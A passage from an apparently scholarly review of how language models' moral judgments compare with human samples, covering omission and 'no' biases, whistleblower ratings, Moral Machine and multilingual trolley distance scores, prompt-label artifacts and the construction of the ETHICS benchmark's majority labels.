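| Gemini-2.0-flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16 points |

These rates are for models alone, so they cannot show amplification. If people had an omission contrast of 20 points on these scenarios, four of the models would have a larger contrast and four would have a smaller one, including one that leans toward action.

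The size of the measured effect also depends on the choice of scenarios. Lee and colleagues kept scenarios on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher had given conflicting answers. The average omission bias rate was about 30% on the scenarios they kept and 12% on a random sample of those they discarded. A comparison with people is therefore fair only if both answer the same dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues did give people and models the same dilemmas, but Lee and colleagues object that 13 pairs are too few for reliable estimates of individual models.

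Their own benchmark has a different weakness because inaction always corresponds to the answer "no". A model that answered "no" to every question would get an omission bias rate of 100%.

### The bias toward "no"

Cheung and colleagues' preregistered second study separated a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no" by changing the wording of the question while keeping the physical action the same. 404 Media gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate needs help. One question is whether the person should leave the meeting to help, and the other is whether they should stay in the meeting instead. A model that answers "no" to both gives contradictory advice.

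In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the models again showed a stronger omission bias than people, and most of them were also biased toward answering "no". The published paper reports 474 participants. An earlier abstract reported 490 and named GPT-4o as an exception to the "no" bias.

A third preregistered study, with 491 people, again found both biases in models, this time on everyday dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". According to 404 Media, the wording of these questions made an average difference of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models.

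Cheung and colleagues describe the "no" bias as something people don't have. But people showed a gap of 4.6 points in the third study, so its evidence is better described as a difference in size. The least affected model's gap is 5.2 points larger than the human gap, and a modest change in the human gap could remove that difference. The most affected model's gap is 29.1 points larger, so removing the difference would take a much bigger change.

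A few careless respondents could also hide a "no" bias in people. Someone who answers "yes" to everything approves of an act under one wording and disapproves of it under the other. If 5% of a sample did this, they would shift the human contrast about 5 points toward "yes" and could cancel a real "no" bias of about that size among everyone else. Attention checks may have removed such people from these studies, but a human contrast near zero also requires a good sample before it can be taken as evidence that people have no bias.

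The finding about "no" is based on answers from samples of 474 and 491 people. Their recruitment is less reassuring than the first study's, because the published abstract describes only the first study's sample as representative.

In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Because Centaur was also fine-tuned, the result suggests that the biases come from something specific to chatbot training. It also weakens the explanation that a model needs fine-tuning to follow the instructions before it can show any bias, which was a worry with Raimondi and colleagues' results on the Knobe effect. This comparison does not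 depend on the human sample, but it covers only one family of models.

### Judgments of a whistleblower

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) measured several contrasts in one case. A physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for services never provided. Bauer either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper. People and models rated Bauer's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales.

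The human data came from two earlier studies by Brotzeller and colleagues. In the first, 125 people read the events as something that had just happened in their own team. In the second, 742 people read that they had heard about the events some time later. Five models answered both versions, 200 times for each of the four endings. Each answer came with an invented age, gender and student status chosen to resemble the human sample.

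This table gives the change in the average rating from silence to any kind of disclosure, using the first version. The 95% confidence intervals are for people.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 [0.86, 1.60] | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 [2.03, 3.07] | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
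| Wish to help others | −0.01 [−0.50, 0.48] | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 [−1.22, −0.38] | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | +0.66 [0.28, 1.05] | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

All five models' effects were in the same direction as people's on character and duty, but not all were larger. For character, three models had contrasts well above the human interval, DeepSeek-V3 fell inside it, and Llama's contrast was about half the human one. An average across the models would hide these differences. Gemini's change of 4.95 on duty is almost the largest possible, since a six-point scale allows a change of at most 5.

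The ratings of Bauer's wish to help others differ more fundamentally, because disclosure raised every model's rating but left the human rating unchanged. Llama's contrast is only slightly above the human interval, and a human sample would match it if disclosure raised the rating by two-thirds of a point. Matching any other model would take an increase of at least 1.7 points, which seems unlikely from a change of sample alone. Disclosure also raised people's ratings of Bauer's hostility but lowered those of three models, so the models' ratings did not fully reflect the suspicion that whistleblowers attract.

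A high correlation can hide such failures. Llama's character ratings for the four endings correlated at 0.92 with people's, yet its averages were 4.09 for silence and 4.08 for disclosure to the newspaper. With only four averages, a model can get a high correlation by matching people on some endings, even if it misses the difference they see between two others.

### What the two human samples add

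Wu and Dreher's two human samples offer a rare chance to see how much people's results can vary within one paradigm. Brotzeller and colleagues recruited the smaller sample through a university mailing list and the website of a popular-psychology magazine. Its participants were 34 years old on average, 78% were women and 30% were students. The larger sample came from an online panel, and its participants were 49 on average, with 64% women and 6% students.

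The larger sample rated duty as a motive 0.34 points lower, after adjustment for the ending (95% interval 0.13 to 0.55). The difference was 0.65 standard deviations when the ending was internal reporting, 0.41 for the newspaper, 0.16 for the regulator and only 0.03 for silence, where both samples gave ratings near the bottom of the scale.

A shift that affects only the disclosure endings changes the contrast between silence and disclosure. If the four groups were of equal size, the duty ratings for disclosure fell by about 0.45 points on average, and the human contrast shrank from 2.55 to about 2.1. The effect is still clearly in the same direction, but a model with GPT-4o's contrast of 3.62 would exceed people by about 1.5 points instead of 1.1, and one with DeepSeek-V3's contrast of 1.74 would fall short by about 0.4 instead of 0.8.

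This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the sample, because the wording of the story changed too. The two samples may also differ in unrecorded ways. Wu and Dreher chose the comparison after looking at the data, and they treat it as exploratory for these reasons.

The models' duty ratings differed by only −0.06 to +0.07 points between the two versions, even though the invented respondents were about 16 years older on average in the second. Giving a model the demographic profile of a national sample may therefore be a poor substitute for surveying such a sample.

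### Amplification across 156 experiments

Evidence from many experiments suggests that enlarged effects are common. Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) used language models to repeat 156 scenario experiments from psychology and management. In Wu and Dreher's summary, the models reproduced main effects better than interactions, and their effects were often larger than people's. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) gives reproduction rates of 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions.

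A main effect is the average contrast for one feature. An interaction is a difference between two contrasts, such as a larger effect of intention when the harm is severe. Part of the gap in replication rates between main effects and interactions could come from the human studies. With these definitions, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect in a balanced experiment with two features. Published interactions are therefore more likely than published main effects to be flukes, which there is no reason to expect a model to reproduce.

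The enlarged effects are harder to attribute to the original studies because journals tend to publish large results, so published human effects are more often too big than too small. However, effect sizes measured in standard deviations can exaggerate a model's contrast, as Cohen's d did in *A moral Turing test*.

These results don't establish a general rule about moral judgment, because the 156 experiments also cover many other topics. MoCa and OffTheRails show that a moral effect found in people can also be absent in models.

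### Forced answers

Some of the apparent amplification could come from making models answer "yes" or "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this with 20 familiar moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. In an ordinary yes–no question, the answer word, its printed position and the verdict it expresses change together. Huang varied them separately by asking about approval or opposition, reversing the printed order of the answers and replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels.

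The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. By contrast, several of the newest models' answers looked balanced when the question was reversed, but neutral labels revealed a bias toward one kind of verdict, as large as 0.42 in GPT-5.6-Luna. More reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the responses. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The median correlation between these decisions and the models' answers on a graded scale was 0.87. Huang concludes that forcing the decision into a fixed answer code causes the distortion, and that merely asking for a decision does not.

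People in Cheung and colleagues' studies also answered yes–no questions, but the wording affected them less than it affected the models. The models' stronger "no" bias may therefore give users worse advice when they ask yes–no questions, but it is weak evidence that the models hold a more extreme version of a human moral view. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that even replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. The same caution applies to forced choices in driving dilemmas, where Takemoto found models more uncompromising than people.

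Omission bias may also depend partly on whether models must answer immediately. Lee and colleagues found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias and made answers more consistent across the two versions. But less omission bias sometimes came with more bias toward action, so measuring omission bias alone can overstate a prompt's success.

### Repeated answers from one model

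A human percentage comes from many people who disagree with each other, while a model's percentage often comes from many runs of one system. This difference can make the model's effect look larger than people's even if the model and people respond equally to the feature being tested.

Suppose a respondent says "yes" whenever an underlying leaning is above zero. People's leanings average zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a change in the case raises everyone's leaning by 0.2. The share of people saying "yes" rises from 50% to 58%. Suppose a model's leaning also averages zero and rises by 0.2, but varies between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Its share of "yes" answers rises from 50% to 98%. The contrast is 8 points in people and 48 in the model, although the average leaning changes by the same amount in both.

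Huang found a similar pattern. A model's answers to reversed questions differed most on dilemmas where it was nearly undecided and hardly differed where it leaned strongly one way. A small contrast can therefore also mislead. One version of Gemini 3 Flash seemed almost unbiased because it was nearly undecided on few of the dilemmas and because two large biases pushed its answers in opposite directions.

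Wu and Dreher's design has the advantage that average ratings avoid the jump from 50% to 98%, but averages can hide differences at the ends of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the highest rating on all three questions about duty.

More runs also make a result look more certain without adding new respondents, as Wu and Dreher note about their own simulated participants. In their study, hostility had a weaker association with judgments of character in four of the five models than in people. When Wu and Dreher cut the model data to the size of the human samples, that difference remained significant in more than 99% of random draws for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but in only 75% for Llama and 59% for GPT-4o.

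## Comparisons with the Moral Machine data

Researchers have put the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine's main game to dozens of language models. They usually summarize each model with one number, the distance between its preferences and people's. Each preference is a contrast, but the distance still depends on the exact size of every human contrast, so a different human sample could change it.

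### The game and its players

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car with failed brakes can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the player clicks on the preferred outcome. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test the victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute, and the thirteenth is random. Three more attributes also vary: whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

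The largest of the nine AMCEs are for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age is 0.49, so players spared the younger group in about 74.5% of these choices. The smallest AMCE is 0.06, for staying on course.

These effect sizes depend partly on the design. In the age dilemmas, one group is always younger than the other. Awad and colleagues expected that adding dilemmas between similar groups, with equal weight, would halve the AMCEs for five of the attributes without changing their direction. A choice between two elderly groups, for example, contributes an age effect of zero.

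The players were volunteers, and those who filled in the optional survey were mostly young, male (about 70%) and college-educated, much like the visitors who answered the trolley cases. Awad and colleagues argue that they resemble the internet-connected people most likely to adopt driverless cars early. That may be true, but it doesn't make them a national sample. The standard error on the age AMCE is only 0.0008, but it covers random error, not the effect of who chose to play.

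### Reweighting to the census

To see how much the mix of players mattered, Awad and colleagues compared the American players who had filled in the survey with 15 million census records. They sorted both groups into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, then weighted each player by their cell's share of the census data divided by its share of the players. They dropped 20 cells that had no players, which held less than 4% of the census data.

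Reweighting made little difference to the AMCEs, except for the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest preferences kept their order and changed only slightly. This suggests that the sample's imbalances in age, sex, income and education had little effect on most of the estimates, but reweighting assumes that the people in each demographic group who played the game resemble those who didn't. Awad and colleagues call that a strong assumption and say the check cannot establish what a representative sample would have chosen. The check also covers only one country.

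The weights left out religion, one of the traits most strongly associated with players' choices. A player one standard deviation more religious was more inclined to spare humans over pets, by an amount the paper prints as 0.09%. But the regression predicts a choice coded as 0 or 1, so a coefficient of 0.09 would mean 9 percentage points. On that reading, a sample half a standard deviation more religious would spare humans 4.5 points more often, and the AMCE would rise by 0.09.

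The directions of the players' preferences look safer to rely on. Awad and colleagues split 492,921 players by each of six traits (age, sex, income, education, politics and religion), and both groups in every split favored the same side on all nine attributes.

### How a distance turns contrasts into targets

The usual score is the Euclidean distance between a model's list of AMCEs (m) and the human list (h):

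distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

A model scores zero only if it matches the size of every human contrast. Each human AMCE is therefore a target level, and the score penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount.

The following example uses three attributes and invented numbers.

| | More lives | The young | Women | Distance from website players | Distance from national sample |
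|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website players | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | – | – |
| National sample | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

Models A and B match the direction of every human preference, but B is four times as far from the website players as A. Model C prefers to spare men, which is the opposite of the human preference, but still scores much better than B. If the national sample replaces the players, A and B swap places, even though the human preferences all keep the same direction. The shift of 0.2 in each AMCE corresponds to 10 percentage points in the share of choices. This shift is probably larger than reweighting by age and sex would produce, but smaller shifts would be enough to reorder models whose distances differ by 0.1.

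### Which preferences the models shared

Takemoto gave up to 50,000 text versions of the dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The two OpenAI models' judgments were closest to people's, and PaLM 2's were furthest away.

Most of the models leaned the same way as people on the strongest preferences, but Llama 2 was close to neutral between humans and pets, and PaLM 2 leaned slightly toward saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why, it often replied that its choice would kill fewer people, which was false. Its negative AMCE may therefore reflect miscounting rather than an unusual moral view. Every model except Llama 2 mildly favored the less fit, whereas people favor the fit. Those three models also favored women and pedestrians, as people do, but more strongly.

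*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the comparison to 52 models, the newest from late 2024. The table gives approximate AMCEs for two OpenAI families. The human values are the paper's rounded figures, which vary slightly between passages.

| Preference for sparing | People | GPT-4 | Most GPT-4o and o1 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 |
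| More lives | 0.6–0.7 | above 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Those crossing legally | 0.3–0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Women | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| The fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Fitness is the only attribute here on which the models reversed the human preference. On the others, the models had the same preferences as humans, mostly more strongly, though the GPT-4o models' preference for the young was weaker, at 0.2 against 0.5 for humans. Other model families reversed more attributes. Claude 3 Opus, for example, preferred passengers, people of lower status and the less fit.

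The models' preferences may be stronger partly because the models always received a written description, while people saw pictures and could click for one. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among players who had opened the description, and concluded that their AMCEs might be too small. Those players chose to click, so they may have been more attentive to begin with. Even so, people who had to read every dilemma might also have shown stronger preferences.

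The distances in the large-scale study ranged from 0.6 for one version of GPT-4 to about 2.0 for two small Gemma 2 models from Google. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but the gap disappeared when open models with 10 billion parameters or fewer were left out.

A program that chose at random provides a baseline for these distances. It would have an AMCE of zero on every attribute, so its distance from people would be the distance of the human values from zero. With the rounded values above, and 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status and 0.06 for staying on course, that comes to between 1.1 and 1.2. The median open model was therefore about as far from people as the random program. So was Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, although it had strong preferences and shared several of the human ones. A distance of 1.2 can result from having no preferences or from having a mixture of exaggerated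 and reversed ones.

### The multilingual trolley study

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, applied a similar score to 19 models in 107 languages. They kept only the six attributes of the victims, wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them with Google Translate, and presented the options in both orders. Their misalignment score, which runs from 0 to 2.45, is the distance between the model's list of percentages and people's, such as how often each spares the young.

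An AMCE from two-sided choices is twice the share, minus one, so a distance of 0.6 between shares equals a distance of 1.2 between AMCEs for the same attributes. The scores from the two projects are therefore not interchangeable.

Three models scored below 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o Mini scored worst, mainly because its answers were all-or-nothing. For instance, it spared humans over pets 100% of the time. Jin and colleagues describe this as a lack of diversity. But they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. This can make even a slight preference look absolute.

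The score penalizes this heavily on attributes where people are nearly evenly divided. With the rounded human values, a model that took the majority's side in every dilemma would score about 0.8, and random answers would score about 0.55. Jin and colleagues scored models against individual countries, so the exact figures would differ, but random answers would probably have beaten most of the 19 models. The correlations are consistent with this, since overall misalignment correlated most strongly with gender (0.87), where the worst models strongly favored women and people had only a weak preference.

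So a model can score poorly here even if it agrees with the human majority on every question. Whether that counts as misalignment depends on what the model is for. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for a population needs it to reproduce that population's percentages, but it isn't obvious that a chatbot giving advice should answer at random on questions that divide people.

### What changing "Case 1" to "(A)" did

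Oh and Demberg reran Takemoto's experiment and found that his program did not place the options favoring a given value of an attribute equally often under each label. For instance, the option that favored the larger group was "Case 1" in 6,256 of 8,342 dilemmas, or 75%. A model that always answered "Case 1" would get an AMCE of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for sparing more lives, not far from the human value. For two attributes, pedestrians versus passengers and swerving versus staying on course, each value always came under the same label, so a preference for one label could by itself produce an AMCE of 1 or −1.

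When Oh and Demberg switched the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 either gave no valid answer or almost always chose "(B)", and its AMCEs were nearly the reverse of the originals. The imbalance in Takemoto's dilemmas explains how this could happen, because always choosing the second option produces a full set of apparent preferences, including one for saving fewer lives.

The same explanation works less well for Llama 2's original AMCEs. Oh and Demberg also attribute these to a bias toward answering "Case 1", but Llama 2 gave that answer only 53% of the time. A bias of that size would add just 0.03 to the AMCE for sparing more lives, unless it was much stronger in some kinds of dilemma than in others.

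GPT-4 leaned more heavily toward one label, answering "Case 2" 59% of the time and "Case 1" 33% of the time on a balanced set of dilemmas, with the rest invalid. In the original set, a lean like this could have raised or lowered its AMCE for pedestrians by about 0.29. The large-scale study used Takemoto's method and prompts, so it may have the same flaw. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the AMCE for pedestrians jumped from −0.7 to 0.7. Either a switch in the favored label or a real change of preference could explain this jump.

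Balancing the dilemmas removes the false preferences but doesn't make a model consistent. Oh and Demberg tested four open models on the balanced set in 16 formats that didn't change the content of the dilemmas. Some swapped the order of the options, and others changed the punctuation or asked the model to answer for itself instead of for the car. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas.

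It did much better on some attributes than on others. The next table uses about 1,000 dilemmas per attribute in which the two groups differed only in that attribute. An answer counts as changed unless the original prompt, the altered prompt and the altered prompt with "(A)" and "(B)" all produced the same choice. Random answers would count as changed 75% of the time.

| Attribute | Changed when the options swapped places | Average over seven alterations |
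|---|---|---|
| Species | 4% | 16% |
| Number of lives | 16% | 22% |
| Social status | 39% | 45% |
| Fitness | 78% | 59% |
| Age | 73% | 59% |
| Gender | 76% | 70% |

Llama 3.1 70B therefore had a fairly stable preference for humans and for larger groups, but its answers on gender were close to random. The model could follow the task. When one option killed nobody, it picked that option more than 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% of the time with the letter labels.

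Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. Their evidence justifies this conclusion for Llama 2 and for the distances, but not for every finding, since their own results support the two preferences that Takemoto found most widely shared. Changed answers also don't necessarily change an AMCE. If a model is nearly indifferent between men and women, its choices will flip often, but the flips can cancel out and leave the AMCE near zero. Oh and Demberg did not try the altered prompts on GPT-4, so it is unclear how well its preferences hold up.

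Jin and colleagues' check was more favorable. They reworded the prompt in five ways for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, and at least four of the five wordings produced the same answer 75.9% of the time, compared with 37.5% for random answers. But rewording the prompt is a different test from changing the option labels. Fewer than four wordings agreed in the other 24% of cases, which could change the percentages a lot on the attributes where people are most divided.

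### Prompt wording against human sample

Prompt wording looks like a bigger problem for these comparisons than the makeup of the human sample. New labels reversed nearly all of one model's AMCEs. Reweighting American players to match the census changed most human AMCEs only slightly, and splitting players by a demographic trait reversed none of them. A researcher with a limited budget would learn more from balancing the options and trying several prompts than from replacing the website players with a national sample.

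The evidence on the two sides is uneven, however. Oh and Demberg changed the prompts, but none of these studies replaced the Moral Machine players with another human sample. The evidence that wording matters is also strongest for small, old models. As models become less sensitive to labels, the human sample will account for more of the remaining uncertainty.

The format also affects people's answers. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the forced choice produced players' apparent wish to treat lives unequally by sex, age or wealth. If they are right, even the direction of a human AMCE for gender or status may not describe what people want from a car when they have other options. Having a national sample play the same game would not fix this problem.

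How much these problems matter depends on the claim. The claim that larger models prefer to save more lives, as people do, is about the direction of a preference. The human preference is strong enough that no plausible change of sample would reverse it, and Llama 3.1 70B kept the same preference through most changes of wording. The claim that GPT-4 is closer to people than GPT-4o is less secure because it rests on distances of about 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4 and 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o. Label habits or a moderate shift in several human AMCEs could account for a gap of that size.

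Claims that rank countries or languages are weaker still. The game's players varied by country. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group of mostly Latin American ones. Some of this variation is surely cultural, since differences from the United States in the game correlated at 0.49 with a separate measure of cultural distance. But the players also came from different parts of the population in each country. Awad and colleagues included countries with as few as 101 players. If each of those 101 played one session, the standard error on an AMCE like the one for age would be about 0.06. With that much error on all nine attributes, a model that matched the country's population exactly would typically be about 0.18 away from its players.

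Jin and colleagues report misalignment scores for Llama 3.1 70B of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. For each language, the model answers a translated prompt, and the human target comes from the countries where people speak that language. A lower score in Chinese could therefore mean that the model answers differently in Chinese, or that Chinese players happened to give answers closer to those the model gives in every language. The Moral Machine website existed in only ten languages. For most of the 107 languages, the human reference consists of people who played in another language or relied on the pictures, and they may differ from their compatriots in education and internet use. Jin and colleagues found no general disadvantage for languages with few speakers, but such differences between the human samples could hide one.

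## Scores for agreement with majority labels and vote shares

The Moral Machine scores penalize a model for missing a human percentage by any amount. Many other benchmarks use a **majority label**. Researchers ask several people about an item, treat the most common answer as correct, and count how often the model gives it. A majority label is still a level, but asking a different sample of people usually leaves it unchanged and only occasionally reverses it.

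### When a label flips

Suppose that a share p of one sample says "yes" to an item, and that a new sample shifts this share by d. The label flips only if the shift goes toward the minority answer and is larger than the share's distance from 50%:

|d| > |p − 50%|

A shift of just over 6 points toward "no" flips the majority label of an item at 56% "yes", while an item at 95% needs a shift of more than 45 points. The smaller shift is close to the 5.8 points by which Pew's opt-in samples missed known facts on average. If a national sample is stricter than the crowdworkers by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, the first item falls from 56% to 44% and its label flips, while the second falls from 95% to 92% and keeps its label. A percentage or a mean rating would change in both cases.

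A majority label can also differ from the majority view in the population the raters came from. Suppose 14 of 25 raters, or 56%, say "yes" to an item. The standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 25), or about 10 points, so the 6-point margin over 50% is well within random error. If two of the 14 had answered differently, the label would be "no". At 95% agreement, the standard error is about 4 points and the margin over 50% is 45 points, about ten times the standard error.

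This table gives the chance that a random sample of raters produces the wrong label for its own population, before any change of sample.

| Raters | 56% of the population says "yes" | 95% says "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 27% | practically zero |

MoCa's "ambiguous" label for close stories doesn't avoid the problem, because it creates two cutoffs where a label can change instead of one.

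Adding raters reduces the random error but not the sample shift. The number of labels that would flip with a new sample depends heavily on how many items have vote shares near 50%, so researchers can reduce flips by removing those items.

### The construction of ETHICS

The ETHICS benchmark takes this approach. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* to test whether models can predict widely shared moral judgments. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, four named after ideas in moral philosophy and one after common sense.

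| Part | What the model must judge | Writers | Raters | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | MTurk workers | 5 MTurk workers | At least 4 agreed |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | MTurk workers | 5 MTurk workers | At least 4 agreed |
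| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a given trait | MTurk workers | 3 MTurk workers | All 3 agreed |
| Utilitarianism | Which scenario is more pleasant for the person in it | MTurk workers | 7 MTurk workers | A majority agreed with the ranking |
| Commonsense, short | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | MTurk workers | 5 MTurk workers | At least 4 agreed |
| Commonsense, long | The same | Reddit users | Reddit voters (at least 100 votes) | At least 95% of votes agreed |

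The writers were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain who had passed a qualification test. They usually supplied the intended answers, for example by writing two reasonable and two unreasonable excuses, and other workers then relabeled the items. The long items come from "Am I the Asshole?", where people vote by upvoting a comment that gives a verdict. These votes are less independent than the MTurk labels because people can see the comment they are endorsing.

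The researchers removed much of the disagreement before any rater saw an item. They avoided asking writers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they removed highly political or sexual Reddit posts. They also assume ordinary circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason to do it.

### Stable labels and a narrower test

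The filter makes the labels more stable, but it can still let through items that divide people. An item that 95% of the worker population would answer the same way passes the four-out-of-five test 98% of the time, while an item that splits the population evenly still passes 37.5% of the time by chance. The rule for utilitarianism is looser, since four of seven raters (57%) are enough to keep a pair of scenarios, about the same share as for the fragile item above.

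Hendrycks and colleagues also had ten MTurk workers in India relabel each short commonsense item in the test set, and the workers' majority label matched the original 93.9% of the time. They suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. If so, the 6.1% mismatch rate overstates the moral disagreement. An American national sample would probably reverse fewer of these labels, because its members share a language and a country with the original raters.

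On yes-or-no items, a score can only change where a label flips:

new score = old score − (share of items that flipped and the model had right) + (share that flipped and it had wrong)

If 6.1% of labels flip, a model's score changes by at most 6.1 points. The gap between two models can change by up to 12.2 points, but only if they disagree on every flipped item.

The bigger risk is that the filter passes questions on which the crowdworkers agree but the country is divided. Similar workers wrote, filtered and labeled the items, so their agreement is good evidence of a national consensus only on matters where they resemble the nation. A question about religious duty, for instance, could look settled if most of the workers happened to be secular.

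After filtering, a high score can show that a model knows that people condemn kicking a dog, but not that it takes the same side as most people on euthanasia or recognizes how divided they are. Hendrycks and colleagues say that ETHICS is not for dilemmas on which people disagree significantly. They set aside about 1,000 Reddit posts on which between 40% and 60% of votes went each way, then tested whether models could tell these from the clear cases. The three models they tried scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where 50% is chance. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test covers contested cases, which the main score leaves out. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, also excludes examples with split evaluations, so it has the same limit.

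### Near-identical sentences

The justice, deontology and virtue parts of ETHICS include contrasts in the score, because a model gets credit only if it labels every item in a group of related examples correctly. In one deontology example, someone asks, "Could you walk my dog now?" Saying that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago is a reasonable excuse, but saying that the neighbors don't walk their dog is not. A model that gives the same answer to all four items in a justice group gets no credit, and one that guesses gets all four right 6.3% of the time.

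The model must therefore respond to the detail that changes, and in the same direction as people. But the score also depends on levels. Suppose a model gives a good excuse a 45% chance of being reasonable and a bad one a 5% chance. The contrast is 40 points in the right direction, but the model fails because it calls both excuses unreasonable. A model that gives them 55% and 45% passes with a contrast of only 10 points.

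The edits also don't isolate one moral factor, which was a goal of OffTheRails. In a pair from the virtue part, Eric sees a man running toward an elevator and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. His action, his apparent intention and the result for the man all change. A model that gets this pair right may be responding to any of them.

Scoring items in groups also makes the score more sensitive to flipped labels. If 6.1% of labels flipped independently, 22% of groups of four would contain at least one flipped label. This is only an illustration, because the check with Indian raters covered only commonsense items, but it suggests that all-or-nothing scores could depend more on the raters than ordinary accuracy does.

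Utilitarianism comes closest to a pure contrast because its labels show only which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Workers who found every scenario a little less pleasant would rank them in the same order. But these rankings are hardly moral judgments, since workers ranked the scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would find them. One pair compares eating a sour apple with eating a laundry pod. The short commonsense items also come in similarly worded pairs, but the researchers score each item separately, so a model that labels every action morally wrong is correct on about half of them.

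### New raters for 500 ETHICS items

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part. They chose items that seemed to need moral judgment and not just common sense or attention to obvious words. Three raters from a pool of five labeled each item, and the pool had a broadly Central European background.

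Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the majority label on 88.9% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and ChatGPT 5.2 on 88.3%. The best open model, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, matched it on 85.9%. The top three differ by about three items in 500, which is too small a difference to rank them.

The raters' agreement with each other was 0.881, close to the top models' scores, but it measures agreement between pairs of individuals, while the models' scores measure agreement with a majority. With three raters and two possible answers, pairwise agreement of 0.881 means that the raters were unanimous on about 82% of items and split two to one on the other 18%. The average rater therefore matched the majority on about 94% of items, about 5 points more than the best model. This comparison favors the raters, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

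The raters split two to one on roughly 90 items, and a single different rater could have flipped the label on each. Only three items separate the top models. The raters also come from one region. All three thought it reasonable for a truck seller to say he deserved good word-of-mouth from a customer, while the three top models did not. Raters elsewhere might agree with the models.

Machidon and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people and models gave the same reasons for the same labels. In one item, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth "because I stole this car". All the raters and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three raters called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, the raters' most common reason was that the excuse was irrelevant (37.9%), while the top models' most common reason was that something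 was morally wrong (57.0%).

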